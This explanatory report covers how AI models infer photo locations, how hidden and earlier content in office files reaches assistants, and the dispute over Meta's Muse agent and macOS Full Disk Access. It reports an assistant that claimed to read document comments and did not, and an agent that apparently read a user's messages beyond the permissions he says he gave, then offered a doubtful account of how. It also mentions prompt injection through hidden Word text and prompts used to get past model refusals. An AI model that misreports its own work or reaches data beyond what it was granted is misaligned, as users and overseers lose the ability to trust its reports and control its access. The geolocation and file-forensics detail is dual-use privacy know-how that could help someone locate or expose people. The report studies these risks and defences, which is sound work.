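During training, a model learns which visual features tend to appear in which places. If a photo shows a sign in a language that several countries share, a road marking used in only one of them may identify the country. Plants and building styles can then narrow the location to a region, and a shop name can narrow it to a street.

In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) catalogued such clues for a benchmark called EarthWhere. They collected online videos in which people explain step by step how they located an image. Volunteers then checked 861 clues in 310 images. The clues included road markings, the language of signs and types of pole. Images from online videos are unlikely to carry the original camera's coordinates, so the models had to rely on the picture.

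Some clues matter more than others, and their value depends on what else is in view. Qian and colleagues gave each clue *i* a weight equal to its average contribution across all combinations of the other clues:

`w_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]`

Here *K* is the number of clues, *S* is a set of clues without *i*, and *v(S)* is a score from 0 to 1 for how good an answer the clues in *S* can support. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro estimate these values.

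Suppose a sign alone supports an answer of quality 0.4, a utility pole alone 0.1, and both together 0.9. The sign adds 0.4 on its own and 0.8 after the pole, so its weight is the average, 0.6. The pole adds 0.1 on its own and 0.5 once the sign has narrowed the search, so its weight is 0.3. Because an ordinary detail can matter much more in combination with others, it is hard for a person to judge by eye what a photo reveals.

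EarthWhere also includes 500 panoramas, each with a choice of four countries that are mostly neighbours. The researchers filtered out easy cases, such as street scenes with national flags. Of the 13 models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 56%, and the best model with downloadable weights scored 35%. Random guessing would score 18.5%. The models did up to 42.7% better on street-level images from YouTube, which mainly show Europe and America, than on those from the Chinese site Bilibili.

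### What an agent adds

An agent trying to locate a photo can zoom in, search the web and check its first guess. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such an agent in *GEO-Detective*. It first scores how easy the photo is to locate. The score starts at 50 and gains 30 points for a landmark, up to 20 for readable text, and 15 each for distinctive architecture and natural features. It loses 15 points for poor image quality and 10 for an indoor scene. A clear indoor birthday photo with no text and an unremarkable view would score about 45, which counts as "difficult".

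The agent then chooses among several tools. It can ask the model directly, reuse a prompt that worked on similar photos, or crop the parts of the picture that contain clues. It can also run an image search, open the pages that contain similar pictures, and read their captions and metadata. The model compares each candidate scene with the original. If the answer lacks a country, region or city, or the evidence for it is weak, the agent tries another tool until it has a complete answer or runs out of time.

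Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 photos, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and used another 3,000 to build its store of prompts. The baseline was the same model without the agent's tools and procedure. They measured accuracy by country, state and city instead of by distance, and counted "unknown" as a wrong answer. These are the results for OpenAI's o3:

| Difficulty (photos) | Correct country: o3 alone / agent | Correct city: o3 alone / agent | "Unknown": o3 alone / agent |
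|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (269) | 74.0% / 77.3% | 58.0% / 63.2% | 21.9% / 18.6% |
| Moderate (281) | 60.1% / 57.7% | 30.2% / 28.8% | 29.2% / 26.3% |
| Difficult (349) | 35.5% / 40.1% | 9.7% / 11.7% | 45.8% / 22.6% |
| Very difficult (97) | 25.8% / 28.9% | 8.2% / 9.3% | 55.7% / 28.9% |

Compared with o3 alone, the agent answered for about 81 more of the difficult photos but got the country right for only 16 more. The share of answers that named the correct country fell from about 66% to 52%. This is still a privacy problem, partly because a confident wrong answer could send a harasser to someone else's town.

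With OpenAI's older GPT-4o, the agent reduced country accuracy on easy photos from 87% to 75%. On very difficult photos, the agent raised accuracy from 7% to 16%, but giving GPT-4o only the image search raised it to 25%. Much of the benefit seems to come from searching, and the agent's elaborate procedure sometimes lowers accuracy. Qian and colleagues likewise found that web search improved street-level results by a relative 6.5% on average, but made GPT-4o 13.2% worse at identifying the country.

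Image search may also be less useful for private photos than these tests suggest. The Flickr photos were already public, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe excluding copies of them from the search results. A search engine is unlikely to have a copy of a family's birthday picture. But the gains were small enough that exact matches can't have been very common.

Zhang and colleagues also tested forged location metadata. City accuracy stayed at 27% for o3 alone and 26% for GPT-4o alone, so the models were evidently working from the picture. An agent that can read the coordinates may still use them. In the test Willison reported, o3 opened the file with Python and found the false tags.

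### Accuracy by distance

Naming the right city is much less dangerous than finding the right street. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated photos whose evident subject was a world-famous landmark from all others. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 31% of the landmark photos within 1 kilometre and 82% within 25 kilometres. For the non-landmark photos, which are closer to what people might expect to be anonymous, the figures were 16% and 55%. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro named the correct city for 51% of the non-landmark photos, compared with 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

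More recent models still fail to identify the neighbourhood in most photos. In *Where or Who?* (November 2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested two of them on 4,536 Flickr photos. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash located 24% of the photos to within 1 kilometre, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol located 17%. Those rates are still high enough to concern someone trying to keep a home address secret.

### Recognising the photographer instead of the place

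Jiang and colleagues argue that standard test scores partly measure whether a system recognises who took a photo. Many specialised systems learn from a large collection of photos with known locations, or search such a collection for a match. One person's photos often share a camera, a style and a region. If their photos appear in both the collection and the test, a system can find the location by recognising the photographer.

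The researchers identified photographers by the accounts that uploaded the images. In four of five common benchmarks, between 56% and 98% of test images came from accounts that also had images in the collection. The researchers then rebuilt the collection for OpenStreetView-5M, a benchmark of street-level images, so that it shared no photographers with the test images. As a control, they made another collection of the same size by removing images at random.

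The random removal changed country accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. Separating the photographers reduced it by 27 to 39 points for the three systems in the main test. Having fewer images of certain areas could explain some of that loss, but the drop was 25 to 36 points even on test images from areas the collection still covered.

The rankings changed considerably. These are the results for the top six of 11 systems on a sample of 5,000 images:

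| System | Correct country, usual collection (rank) | Correct country, photographers separated (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| PLONK | 73.6% (1) | 46.9% (4) |
| GeoRanker | 70.8% (2) | 47.8% (3) |
| Nearest-neighbour search | 70.7% (3) | 42.4% (6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.4% (4) | 66.4% (1) |
| QuadTree classifier | 60.4% (5) | 20.2% (11) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57.9% (6) | 57.9% (2) |

The objection applies strongly to the specialised systems, but it makes general models look more dangerous by comparison. Gemini and GPT don't use the benchmark's collection, so their scores stayed the same. However, their training data could include public photos by the same people, and outside researchers can't check this. There is a similar doubt about GEO-Detective because Zhang and colleagues drew its stored examples and test photos from the same dataset. They acknowledge that models may have seen some of the test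 photos in training, though this would affect the agent and its baseline alike.

Matching a photo to others by the same photographer is also a privacy risk. For 568 of the Flickr test photos, the closest match was another picture by the same person, and copying its location gave an answer within 1 kilometre 78% of the time. With that person's photos excluded, the figure was 5%. An agent with access to a whole photo library could similarly locate a picture without coordinates by matching it to one from the same room that still has them.

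### Altering the picture

One easy defence is to put a visible notice in the image. When Zhang and colleagues added text such as "Geolocation of this image is prohibited", o3's rate of "unknown" answers rose from 33% to 94%, and the rate for the agent using o3 rose from 21% to 84%. The notice had little effect on the agent using GPT-4o, whose rate rose only from 10% to 17%. The notice spoils the photo, and it works only if the model complies.

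GeoCloak edits the details that reveal a photo's location. One model lists the clues in the photo and guesses the place. A second model edits the clues, starting with those that are informative but small. It may replace a shop sign, erase an object or add a misleading one, and it can also add faint noise that confuses models. After each edit, GeoCloak checks that the main objects are unchanged and that the image remains similar overall. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds, stopping earlier if the first model can no longer name the correct country. In one example, it replaced a Moroccan-style sofa and the guess changed to Algeria.

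Wu and colleagues tested GeoCloak on photos not dominated by a famous landmark. It cut average city accuracy across 11 combinations of models and methods from 41.2% to 9.9%, while the best earlier defence tested cut it to 19.7%. Two raters scored the overall quality of GeoCloak's images at 4.43 out of 5, against 2.53 and 2.63 for the two earlier defences. In a separate test of attackers who knew about the edits, telling models to disregard suspicious clues raised city accuracy on protected photos from 11.1% to 15.9%.

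GeoCloak's median cost was $0.32 per photo and its median time was 8.3 minutes, which is reasonable for one picture but not for a library of 5,000. It also requires the photo's true location, so users who rely on commercial models must give the providers the location they want to hide. They can avoid this by running open models themselves. The edited picture is also no longer an accurate record. An agent that later reads an altered street sign in the background will get false information, though few people will mind the change.

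In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make subtler changes with a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by gradually removing noise. As the model reconstructs the photo, their software shifts the model's internal representation towards a false location. Three experts rated the results above 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness and similarity to the original. Each photo took about two minutes on a powerful graphics card.

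The method protects a street address much better than a city. Wang and colleagues tested it on everyday photos from California that carried a high privacy risk, using prompts designed to overcome refusals by GPT-5 and Claude:

| Model | Within 1 km: original / protected | Within 25 km: original / protected | Within 200 km: original / protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19% / 2% | 59% / 33% | 89% / 74% |
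| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19% / 2% | 57% / 36% | 80% / 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18% / 3% | 61% / 46% | 99% / 86% |

The first column matters most to a parent worried about strangers finding the house. Someone hiding from an abusive former partner may also need to conceal the city, which this method often fails to do. Wang and colleagues offer a stronger version that repaints houses, trees and plants, but its changes are more visible.

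### Limiting what the model discloses

A provider can try to control the model's answer instead of altering the picture. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang et al., 2026) tested whether 14 leading models give an appropriate amount of location detail. The models often disclosed too much in sensitive contexts, and prompts designed to extract more detail could succeed.

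*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two remedies on 243 of that benchmark's images. People had labelled each image by whether a model should withhold the location, give at most the country or city, or give the exact place. The first remedy was a written privacy policy in the model's instructions, and the second, called steering, changes the model's internal activity as it writes.

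To steer a model, the researchers first read its internal state just before it answers, and use this to predict which level of detail is appropriate. If the prediction is to withhold or to be exact, they adjust the internal state *h* at each step of the answer:

`h′ = h + α × v`

The vector *v* is the average internal state for answers at the desired level minus the average for answers at the middle level, and *α* sets the strength. For the middle level, they leave the model alone. The table gives the share of answers that were more or less specific than the label allowed:

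| Model | Too specific: unchanged / policy / steering | Too vague: unchanged / policy / steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23% / 18% / 17% | 37% / 42% / 29% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44% / 42% / 31% | 9% / 10% / 11% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 41% / 24% / 28% | 21% / 41% / 18% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 26% / 17% / 19% | 41% / 45% / 27% |

The written policy mostly made the models vaguer, even about public landmarks. Steering reduced both kinds of error on three of the four models. Steering lowered scores by less than 3 percentage points on 11 of 12 general tests of image understanding, and by 4.3 points on the other. The policy did little harm to three models, but it reduced InstructBLIP's score on one general test from 76% to 9%.

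Steering is still unreliable. The steered models gave the right level of detail for 54% to 59% of images, and for 29% to 40% under malicious prompts. All four models are small and open, and steering requires access to a model's internals, so users can't apply it to a commercial chatbot themselves. On Qwen3.5-4B, telling the model which level to use worked better than steering (65% of answers at the right level, against 59%). For models that follow instructions well, deciding how much to disclose may be harder than getting the model to stick to that decision.

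### What a permission can still control

An operating system can withhold a photo's coordinates, but it can't withhold every visual clue to the location. Cropping helps when the task doesn't require the whole image. An agent can describe the children and the cake without seeing the view through the window, but it may need the whole scene to sort pictures by occasion. Permissions therefore also have to govern what the agent may infer, disclose and do.

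A ban on inferring location would be hard to verify. A model may recognise a harbour while describing it, and nobody can tell whether it did from a caption that doesn't name the place.

Disclosure is easier to check because software or a person can look for place names and addresses in the output. But the right amount of location detail depends on who is asking and why, as contextual integrity would suggest. Chen and colleagues' labels depend only on what the image shows. Under them, a model should withhold the location of a private home even from a parent who lives there and wants to sort a photo album by place. An agent that knows whose photos it has and what the task is could apply a better rule.

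Actions are the easiest to control, since each search or upload is a separate step that software can block or record. GEO-Detective's image search sends the photo itself to a search engine, which in the tests was mainly Russia's Yandex. An agent that checks its guess this way gives the family's picture to another company, even if it never tells anyone the location. Blocking the search would prevent that disclosure, but the model could still guess the location from the picture alone.

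Agents also need a rule for saving inferences. If an agent writes its guess into the photo's EXIF data or the album's title, inferred content becomes embedded content. Any app that later opens the file may treat the location as fact, even if the guess was wrong.

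## Documents and spreadsheets that keep hidden or earlier content

Office files can hold earlier wording, comments, editors' names and whole sheets of data that the person sharing the file never sees. Software that opens the file can read most of this as ordinary text, so an agent may be able to read what someone deleted instead of having to guess it, as it does with a photo's location.

### Inside a Word file

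A modern Word document (.docx) is a ZIP archive, a type of compressed folder. Anyone can change the extension to .zip and look inside. The archive contains files in XML, a text format that labels data with tags. The main text is in `word/document.xml`, the comments are in `word/comments.xml`, and the names of the author and the last person to save the document are in `docProps/core.xml`.

Suppose a manager named R. Osei lowers the salary in a job offer with Track Changes on, and a colleague adds a comment. The main text would contain something like this:

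```
<w:r><w:t xml:space="preserve">We can offer you </w:t></w:r>
<w:del w:id="1" w:author="R. Osei" w:date="2026-03-02T09:14:00Z">
  <w:r><w:delText>£48,000</w:delText></w:r>
</w:del>
<w:ins w:id="2" w:author="R. Osei" w:date="2026-03-02T09:14:00Z">
  <w:r><w:t>£41,000</w:t></w:r>
</w:ins>
<w:r><w:commentReference w:id="0"/></w:r>
```

The comments file would contain the colleague's remark:

```
<w:comment w:id="0" w:author="L. Brandt" w:date="2026-03-02T10:02:00Z">
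  <w:p><w:r><w:t>She will probably take less.</w:t></w:r></w:p>
</w:comment>
```

Word puts the deleted figure inside `w:del` and its replacement inside `w:ins`, each with the editor's name and the time. The number 0 links the remark to its place in the letter. In the No Markup view, Word displays only "We can offer you £41,000", but the old figure stays in the file until someone accepts the change, and the remark stays until someone deletes it. An applicant who receives the letter in this state can find out what the company nearly offered.

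A Word file can also contain text formatted as hidden and the full version of a cropped picture. Word's Document Inspector finds most of this material and offers to remove it, but the sender has to remember to run it.

### The Iraq dossier's revision log

In February 2003 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's security services as a Word file on the Downing Street website. Glen Rangwala, a politics lecturer at Cambridge, soon found that much of the text came from a US researcher's work. The privacy researcher Richard M. Smith then searched the file to find out who had worked on it (*Microsoft Word bytes Tony Blair in the butt*, 2003).

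Whoever published the dossier saw only the report, but the file also contained a log of its last ten edits. Word couldn't display the log, but Smith extracted it with a small program he had written. Each entry gave a user name and where that person had saved the file. The names pointed to four people: P. Hamill, J. Pratt, A. Blackshaw and M. Khan. A reporter identified them as a Foreign Office official, a Downing Street official, the assistant to the prime minister's press secretary, and a junior press officer. Revisions four and five show Pratt's copy moving from a hard drive to drive A, the floppy drive on computers of that time. Parliamentary hearings that June revealed that Pratt had given Blackshaw the dossier on a floppy disk, to pass on to the US secretary of state, Colin Powell.

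Alastair Campbell, the government's communications director, had to explain the log at those hearings. The log linked names to the anonymous dossier, but most of the political damage came from the copied text, which Rangwala had found by reading. According to its conclusions, as the Acronym Institute reproduces them, the Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Decision to go to War in Iraq* (July 2003) found that the dossier's effect was "almost wholly counterproductive".

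### Earlier versions in a PDF

A PDF can name its author in its properties, and it can contain complete earlier versions of itself. When the government published its next report on Iraq only as a PDF, Smith thought it had learned its lesson, mistakenly claiming that PDFs "do not contain revision logs or hidden author information".

A PDF consists of numbered objects, such as the text of a page, and an index that gives each object's position in the file. A viewer starts at the end of the file, finds the index and follows it to the objects. Software can save an edit incrementally, which means that it leaves the existing bytes alone and adds the changes after them:

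```
original objects | index 1 | end marker | changed objects | index 2 | end marker
```

Suppose object 12 contains the text of page three and begins at byte 9,400. Someone deletes a paragraph, and the software writes a new object 12 at byte 51,000. The second index points to the new object, and to the first index for everything that hasn't changed, so the viewer shows the page without the paragraph. If someone cuts the file off after the first end marker, the original version opens, with the paragraph restored.

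Incremental saving is quick for long documents, and it lets people add to a signed PDF without changing the bytes that the signature covers. Many programs discard the old objects when the user chooses "Save As". Counting end markers is only a rough test for earlier versions, since a PDF prepared for fast web viewing normally has two even if nobody has edited it.

A PDF can also reveal text that looks deleted, even if the file contains no earlier version. If someone draws a black box over a name, the name usually remains underneath as text that software can copy. A proper redaction tool removes the name itself, but saving the file incrementally afterwards would leave the name in the older part of the file.

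### Hidden rows and sheets

Excel's current format is also a ZIP archive of XML files. One of them lists the sheets in the workbook, and a hidden sheet has one additional label:

```
<sheet name="Summary" sheetId="1" r:id="rId1"/>
<sheet name="Staff" sheetId="2" state="hidden" r:id="rId2"/>
```

A hidden row carries the label `hidden="1"`. Excel stores the cells in hidden rows and sheets exactly as it stores visible ones, without encryption, and the label only stops Excel from displaying them. A stricter label for sheets, `veryHidden`, keeps a sheet out of the menu for revealing hidden sheets, but other software can still read it. Pivot tables, which summarise data, often keep a copy of the underlying records, so a workbook can retain a list of employees after someone deletes the sheet it came from.

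The *Checklist* for disclosing spreadsheets from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, lists hiding rows, columns and worksheets among the "ineffective techniques" for keeping information secure. The ICO's fuller guidance, *How do we avoid an accidental breach when personal information is hidden*, recommends converting a spreadsheet to a simple format such as CSV, which is plain text with commas between the cells. Converting the spreadsheet exposes hidden rows, but Excel saves only one sheet at a time as CSV, so someone who checks the CSV file and then sends the original workbook could still send a hidden sheet. The method works best if the sender sends the CSV file they checked.

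### Two British spreadsheets

On 8 August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) published the names of its entire workforce while answering a freedom-of-information request. The requester had asked only how many officers and staff the PSNI had at each rank or grade. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Penalty Notice* (2024) describes what happened hour by hour.

A member of the workforce planning team downloaded personnel data into an Excel file and built the requested table on a new sheet. They then deleted every other tab they could see. Three small dots beside the last remaining tab indicated that the workbook had another sheet, but they didn't know that. The head of workforce planning checked the table and also missed the dots or didn't understand them, as did the official handling the request and the communications staff who approved the release. The official had attached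 the workbook after failing to paste the table into a Word letter.

The remaining sheet, called "SAP DOWNLOAD", held the surnames and initials, ranks, roles, departments, work locations and service numbers of 9,483 people. It was online for about two hours and 20 minutes. Six days after the release, the PSNI said it was confident that dissident republicans, who have attacked police officers in Northern Ireland, had the data. By the end of August, 3,954 officers and staff had referred themselves to the force's threat management group. The ICO fined the PSNI £750,000. The fine would have been £5.6 million without the ICO's policy of lower fines for public bodies.

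The sheet's tab was out of view, but the sheet was not marked as hidden in Excel, so a tool that looks for hidden sheets would not have flagged it. An agent told to read only visible sheets would have read the personnel list too, unless it could work out what the sender had on screen.

The Ministry of Defence made a simpler error that cost far more. In February 2022 an official emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside government to help check Afghans' applications for resettlement in Britain. According to *Oral Statement on Afghan data breach* by John Healey, the then Defence Secretary, the official believed it contained the names of 150 applicants. It actually held 33,345 lines with names and contact details, relating to about 18,700 applicants and in some cases their families, according to the National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025).

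Accounts differ on how the file hid the rest. BBC News' *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak* describes a hidden tab, while Arab News' *‘Chaotic’ UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak* describes hidden rows. The National Audit Office reports only that the data "was not evident to the individual sending it".

The ministry discovered the breach in August 2023, after someone posted details from the file on Facebook. It feared that the Taliban would use the list to find people who had worked with British forces. The High Court granted a super-injunction, an order that bans reporting even of its own existence, which lasted nearly two years. Meanwhile the government set up a secret resettlement scheme. By July 2025 it estimated that 7,355 people were eligible because of the breach and that the scheme would cost about £850 million. An official review that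 year judged it "highly unlikely" that appearing in the spreadsheet would by itself lead the Taliban to act against someone, though Parliament's Defence Committee later heard evidence of continued targeting and did not treat the review as conclusive.

The sender was apparently unaware that spreadsheets could contain hidden data, according to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), a summary of the committee's findings. Since June 2021, government guidance had required staff to check for hidden tabs, columns and rows. The Cabinet Office's *Information Security Review* (2025), carried out in 2023, examined a series of public-sector breaches and found that hidden personal data in spreadsheets was one of three recurring themes.

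### What reaches an AI model

When someone gives an assistant a document, the service or the agent usually runs it through a parser, a program that extracts the text. Parsers differ in what they leave out. For the job offer above, the Python library python-docx returns "We can offer you" with no figure, because its usual text command skips both deleted and inserted text while the change is pending. The converter Pandoc returns the sentence with £41,000, and it has a setting that includes both figures and the colleague's remark, with names and times.

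Spreadsheet parsers tend to return more than the user sees. Pandas, a popular Python data library, includes hidden rows and by default loads only the first sheet in a workbook. In the PSNI file, the personnel list was on a sheet to the left of the table, so it was probably the first sheet. An agent asked to proofread the table could have loaded the names of the whole police service without loading the table.

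| Content | What ordinary text extraction does |
|---|---|
| Word text deleted with Track Changes | Omits it |
| Word comments | Usually omits them unless the program requests them |
| Word text formatted as hidden | Often includes it |
| Hidden spreadsheet rows and columns | Includes them |
| Hidden sheets | Includes them if the program reads every sheet |
| Records kept by a pivot table | Omits them |
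| Earlier version of a PDF | Omits it |
| PDF text under a black box | Includes it |

These are only defaults. An agent that writes its own code can reach everything in the table, for example by unzipping a Word file or cutting a PDF at an earlier end marker. The same ability can protect people. An agent checking the PSNI's file before release could have listed every sheet in the workbook with one line of code and reported that there were two.

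There are few published tests of what assistants actually read. *GPT-5.2 Lies About Reading your Documents* (2025), a blog post by a writer at the University of Virginia, describes a small test. The writer uploaded a short Word file about cats, with comments about the writer's own cat and her toys, and asked for edits based on those comments. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, had replied that it could read comments, but it produced text about dogs. Google's Gemini 3 also missed the comments at first and seemed to read them only after the writer challenged it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the edits correctly.

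The test used one document, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested. The failures are consistent with a parser that drops comments, though the post doesn't establish the cause. They show that an assistant's description of what it has read is poor evidence for an audit. None of the works cited here tests whether assistants reveal tracked changes or hidden cells that the user didn't mention.

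Some products are now designed to read a document's earlier changes. Users can ask Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, who changed a cell in Excel and when. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* explains that Excel tracks supported changes for up to 365 days. A notice from Microsoft (2026) announced that Copilot in Word would also work with tracked changes and comments, with general release beginning in June. These features help people catch up on a shared file after time away. They also let a colleague find out what someone changed months ago without knowing where Excel keeps its history or reading through it.

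Hidden text can also contain instructions to the agent, so it is a security risk as well as a privacy risk. A language model receives the document and the user's request together and may mistake text in the document for the user's instructions, a weakness known as prompt injection. Park reports in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* that ChatGPT can read and act on Word text formatted as hidden. In July 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot alter a report and copy the instructions into the finished file. Two fixes by Microsoft had not removed the underlying flaw, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Removing hidden text before the model reads a file reduces both risks, although visible text can contain instructions too.

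### Version history in the cloud

Google Docs stores a document's earlier versions on Google's servers, not in a file the user handles. Editors can open the version history and see who wrote what, but viewers and commenters cannot. Someone invited to edit can therefore read passages the owner deleted before the invitation. A copy of the document starts a new history without the earlier versions, and a PDF download also omits them.

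Other apps can reach a document's earlier versions through Google Drive's programming interface. The user must first approve a scope, or defined range of access. The app can then list the document's revisions, with the date and editor of each, and download the text of an earlier one. The list may be incomplete for frequently edited documents. The app acts with the user's rights, so it can't read the history of a document that the user can only view.

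| Scope | Which files | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| `drive.file` | Files the app created or the user opened with it | Yes, if the user can edit the file |
| `drive.readonly` | Every file the user can open | Yes, if the user can edit the file |
| `drive.metadata.readonly` | Names and details of every file, without contents | Dates and editors only |

Choosing a single file limits which documents an app can read, but the app can still read earlier versions of that file. If Osei wrote the job offer in Google Docs and picked that one document for an agent to proofread, the agent could read the current letter and any higher salary in an earlier draft. Like other grants for containers, this one applies to the whole file and can't be limited to the current text. Osei could share only the current text by giving the agent a copy.

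A connector, the software that links an assistant to a service such as Drive, can let the model do less than its scope permits. If it offers only commands to search and to read a document's current text, the model can't request old versions, even though the company running the connector could. None of the works cited here establishes whether the Drive connectors for today's main assistants let the model request old versions. An agent that can write code and use the user's access token, the digital key issued under the scope, isn't limited to the connector's commands.

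Access to the whole drive exposes much more than one document's earlier content. It would let Osei's agent read the offers to other candidates and any payroll spreadsheet that a colleague had shared with Osei, without the colleague's consent. An app might request this access so that its agent can find last year's offer letters without someone locating them first. The app could instead use the metadata scope to search by file name, then ask the user to open the right document with the app. File names can also be sensitive, but a list of them reveals far less than the contents of every file.

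## Meta's Muse agent and Full Disk Access on the Mac

A Mac user can expose even more to an agent than a whole cloud drive by turning on Full Disk Access, a setting that lets an app read nearly all the data on the computer, including mail, messages and browsing history. In autumn 2026 the setting was central to a dispute over Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta had launched in September. Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., wrote that Muse had read his private messages after he declined to connect them. Meta replied that Muse could do this only if a user had turned on two separate permissions. Apple soon announced tighter controls.

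### How Full Disk Access works

macOS checks an app's permissions when the app tries to open a protected file. If the file is in the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folder, the Mac displays a prompt and the user can allow or refuse. There is no such prompt for the whole disk. As Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* explains, the user has to add the app in System Settings.

Contacts have their own permission, which an app requests through a standard prompt that includes its reason. Before macOS 27.3, mail, messages and browsing history had no such permissions. The Mac keeps them in separate protected folders, and Full Disk Access gives an app access to all of those folders at once. Apple says this is because backup apps have to copy everything.

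Many other apps ask for Full Disk Access because they need one protected item. Michael Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, gives the example of his spam filter, SpamSieve, which needs the user's mail but not their messages or browsing history. podfeet (2026), in *CCATP #844 — Adam Engst on Full Disk Access on macOS*, describes a similar problem with SetShot, Engst's app for tracking changes to system settings. SetShot only needs to read files, but Full Disk Access also lets it change them.

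An app can't request Full Disk Access through a standard dialog. It also usually has no good way to tell whether it has the permission, according to guidance from Apple's developer forums quoted in The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025). It can only open the right page of System Settings and show the user its own instructions, so most of what the user reads comes from the company that wants the data rather than from Apple. Tsai points out that this helps dishonest developers, because honest ones have to coach users through the same steps.

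Granting the permission also requires trust in the app's security. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) warns that an attacker could compromise the app's supplier to gain the same access. The security researcher Patrick Wardle soon found a related risk in Muse, according to reports collected by Tsai (2026) in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse*. Other software on a Mac could change a hidden Muse setting and redirect the user's dictation to an attacker's server. The attacker could then capture voice prompts and the token that unlocks the user's Muse account, which Wardle said could turn Muse into "the ultimate backdoor".

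In macOS 27, an app with Full Disk Access can no longer rewrite privacy settings because Apple moved the database that stores them, according to a researcher quoted by Tsai in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*.

### What happened to Aten's messages

Muse became available on the Mac on 18 September. Later that month Aten posted screenshots of Muse asking him about a conversation he was having in Apple's Messages app. When he asked how it knew, Muse replied, "I saw the notification previews, not your message history." It had no good answer when he asked how it was getting the previews. On 28 September, AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) reported the accusation as fact, saying Muse was stealing messages "past and present" and uploading them to Meta's cloud.

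Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called the integration "entirely opt-in". A user had to turn on Full Disk Access in macOS and then a Messages connector in Muse. Aten denied granting either permission, according to Grantham-Philips's (2026) Associated Press report, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*.

Aten's own account is hard to follow, and the fullest summary is Nick Heer's *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (2026). Aten wrote that he "had explicitly declined to connect Messages" but found the connector enabled when he later checked Muse's settings. In a second article, he seemed to suggest that Muse could still read his messages after he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off. Heer stresses that Aten didn't state this outright.

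Two developers tested whether Muse could have read the messages without Full Disk Access. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Manton Reece (2026) describes adding test code to his own Mac app. Like Muse, his app runs outside Apple's sandbox, which restricts what an app can reach. macOS blocked the code from opening the Messages database. Reece then tried to reach the database through Terminal, a program that might already have Full Disk Access. This triggered a prompt asking whether his app could control Terminal, which Aten would presumably have noticed.

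Jeff Johnson installed Muse on a virtual Mac and recorded what a new user sees. Muse opened the Full Disk Access page in System Settings, but the user still had to turn the permission on. Johnson concluded that if Muse had uploaded the Messages database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point, because Muse would otherwise have needed an unknown security flaw in macOS.

If Muse read the database, these tests make it very likely that Aten had turned on Full Disk Access. In Tsai's version, Muse asked for the permission, and Aten either forgot granting it or didn't understand what he was doing. This is kinder than Johnson's version and probably closer to the truth. Muse's own explanation is weak evidence, and Reece thinks it was a hallucination.

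Muse may also have kept its access after Aten turned the permission off. Tsai's *Reporting a Full Disk Access Bug to Apple* quotes a user who found in 2023, after upgrading macOS, that apps could still read the Mail folder after he had revoked their access. Apple closed the case without identifying a security issue. But even without a bug, Muse could have appeared to still have access by using messages it had already copied. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen.

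The tests provide no evidence about the Messages connector, which is a setting in Meta's software. Aten says he declined it. If he did, and Muse read the messages anyway, Muse exceeded what he had allowed even if he had turned on Full Disk Access, because Meta itself says Muse needed both permissions. Aten might also have turned on the connector by mistake, or Muse might have turned it on by itself. None of the works cited here includes a record that would show which of these happened.

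### Apple's response

Apple announced on 2 October that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed people's data "without users' full knowledge and understanding". It said the risk would grow as AI agents became more capable, and that communication apps could also expose the people a user writes to. In future, users would grant the permission only through "very explicit user action". Apple named no app, but Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, considered the announcement a clear response to Muse and similar agents.

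The second beta of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November, revealed the details of the new procedure, which Tsai (2026) describes in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*. When someone adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is now "Choose Folders", which gives the app access to only the protected folders the user selects. To grant full access, the user must choose to bypass the system's protections, click a red "OK" button for each type of data the app could reach, and then enter a password. Afterwards, a red stop sign stays beside the app's name in the Files & Folders settings.

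Apple also changed the permission that lets one app control others. In macOS 27.2, a single switch allowed an app to send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app. Version 27.3 splits it into an Accessibility setting for assistive technology and a setting for automation tools called System & App Protection Override. Hackett (2026), citing 9to5Mac, reports in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* that the second setting lets a user choose which apps a tool may control, for example Mail but not Messages. The menu bar shows an indicator when one app is controlling another, and users can require an app to ask every time.

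The two settings overlap. Tsai (2026) writes in *System & App Protection Override* that an app with control over other apps can indirectly reach some of their data. So a user who denies an agent access to the Messages folder but lets it control the Messages app may still have given it access to their conversations.

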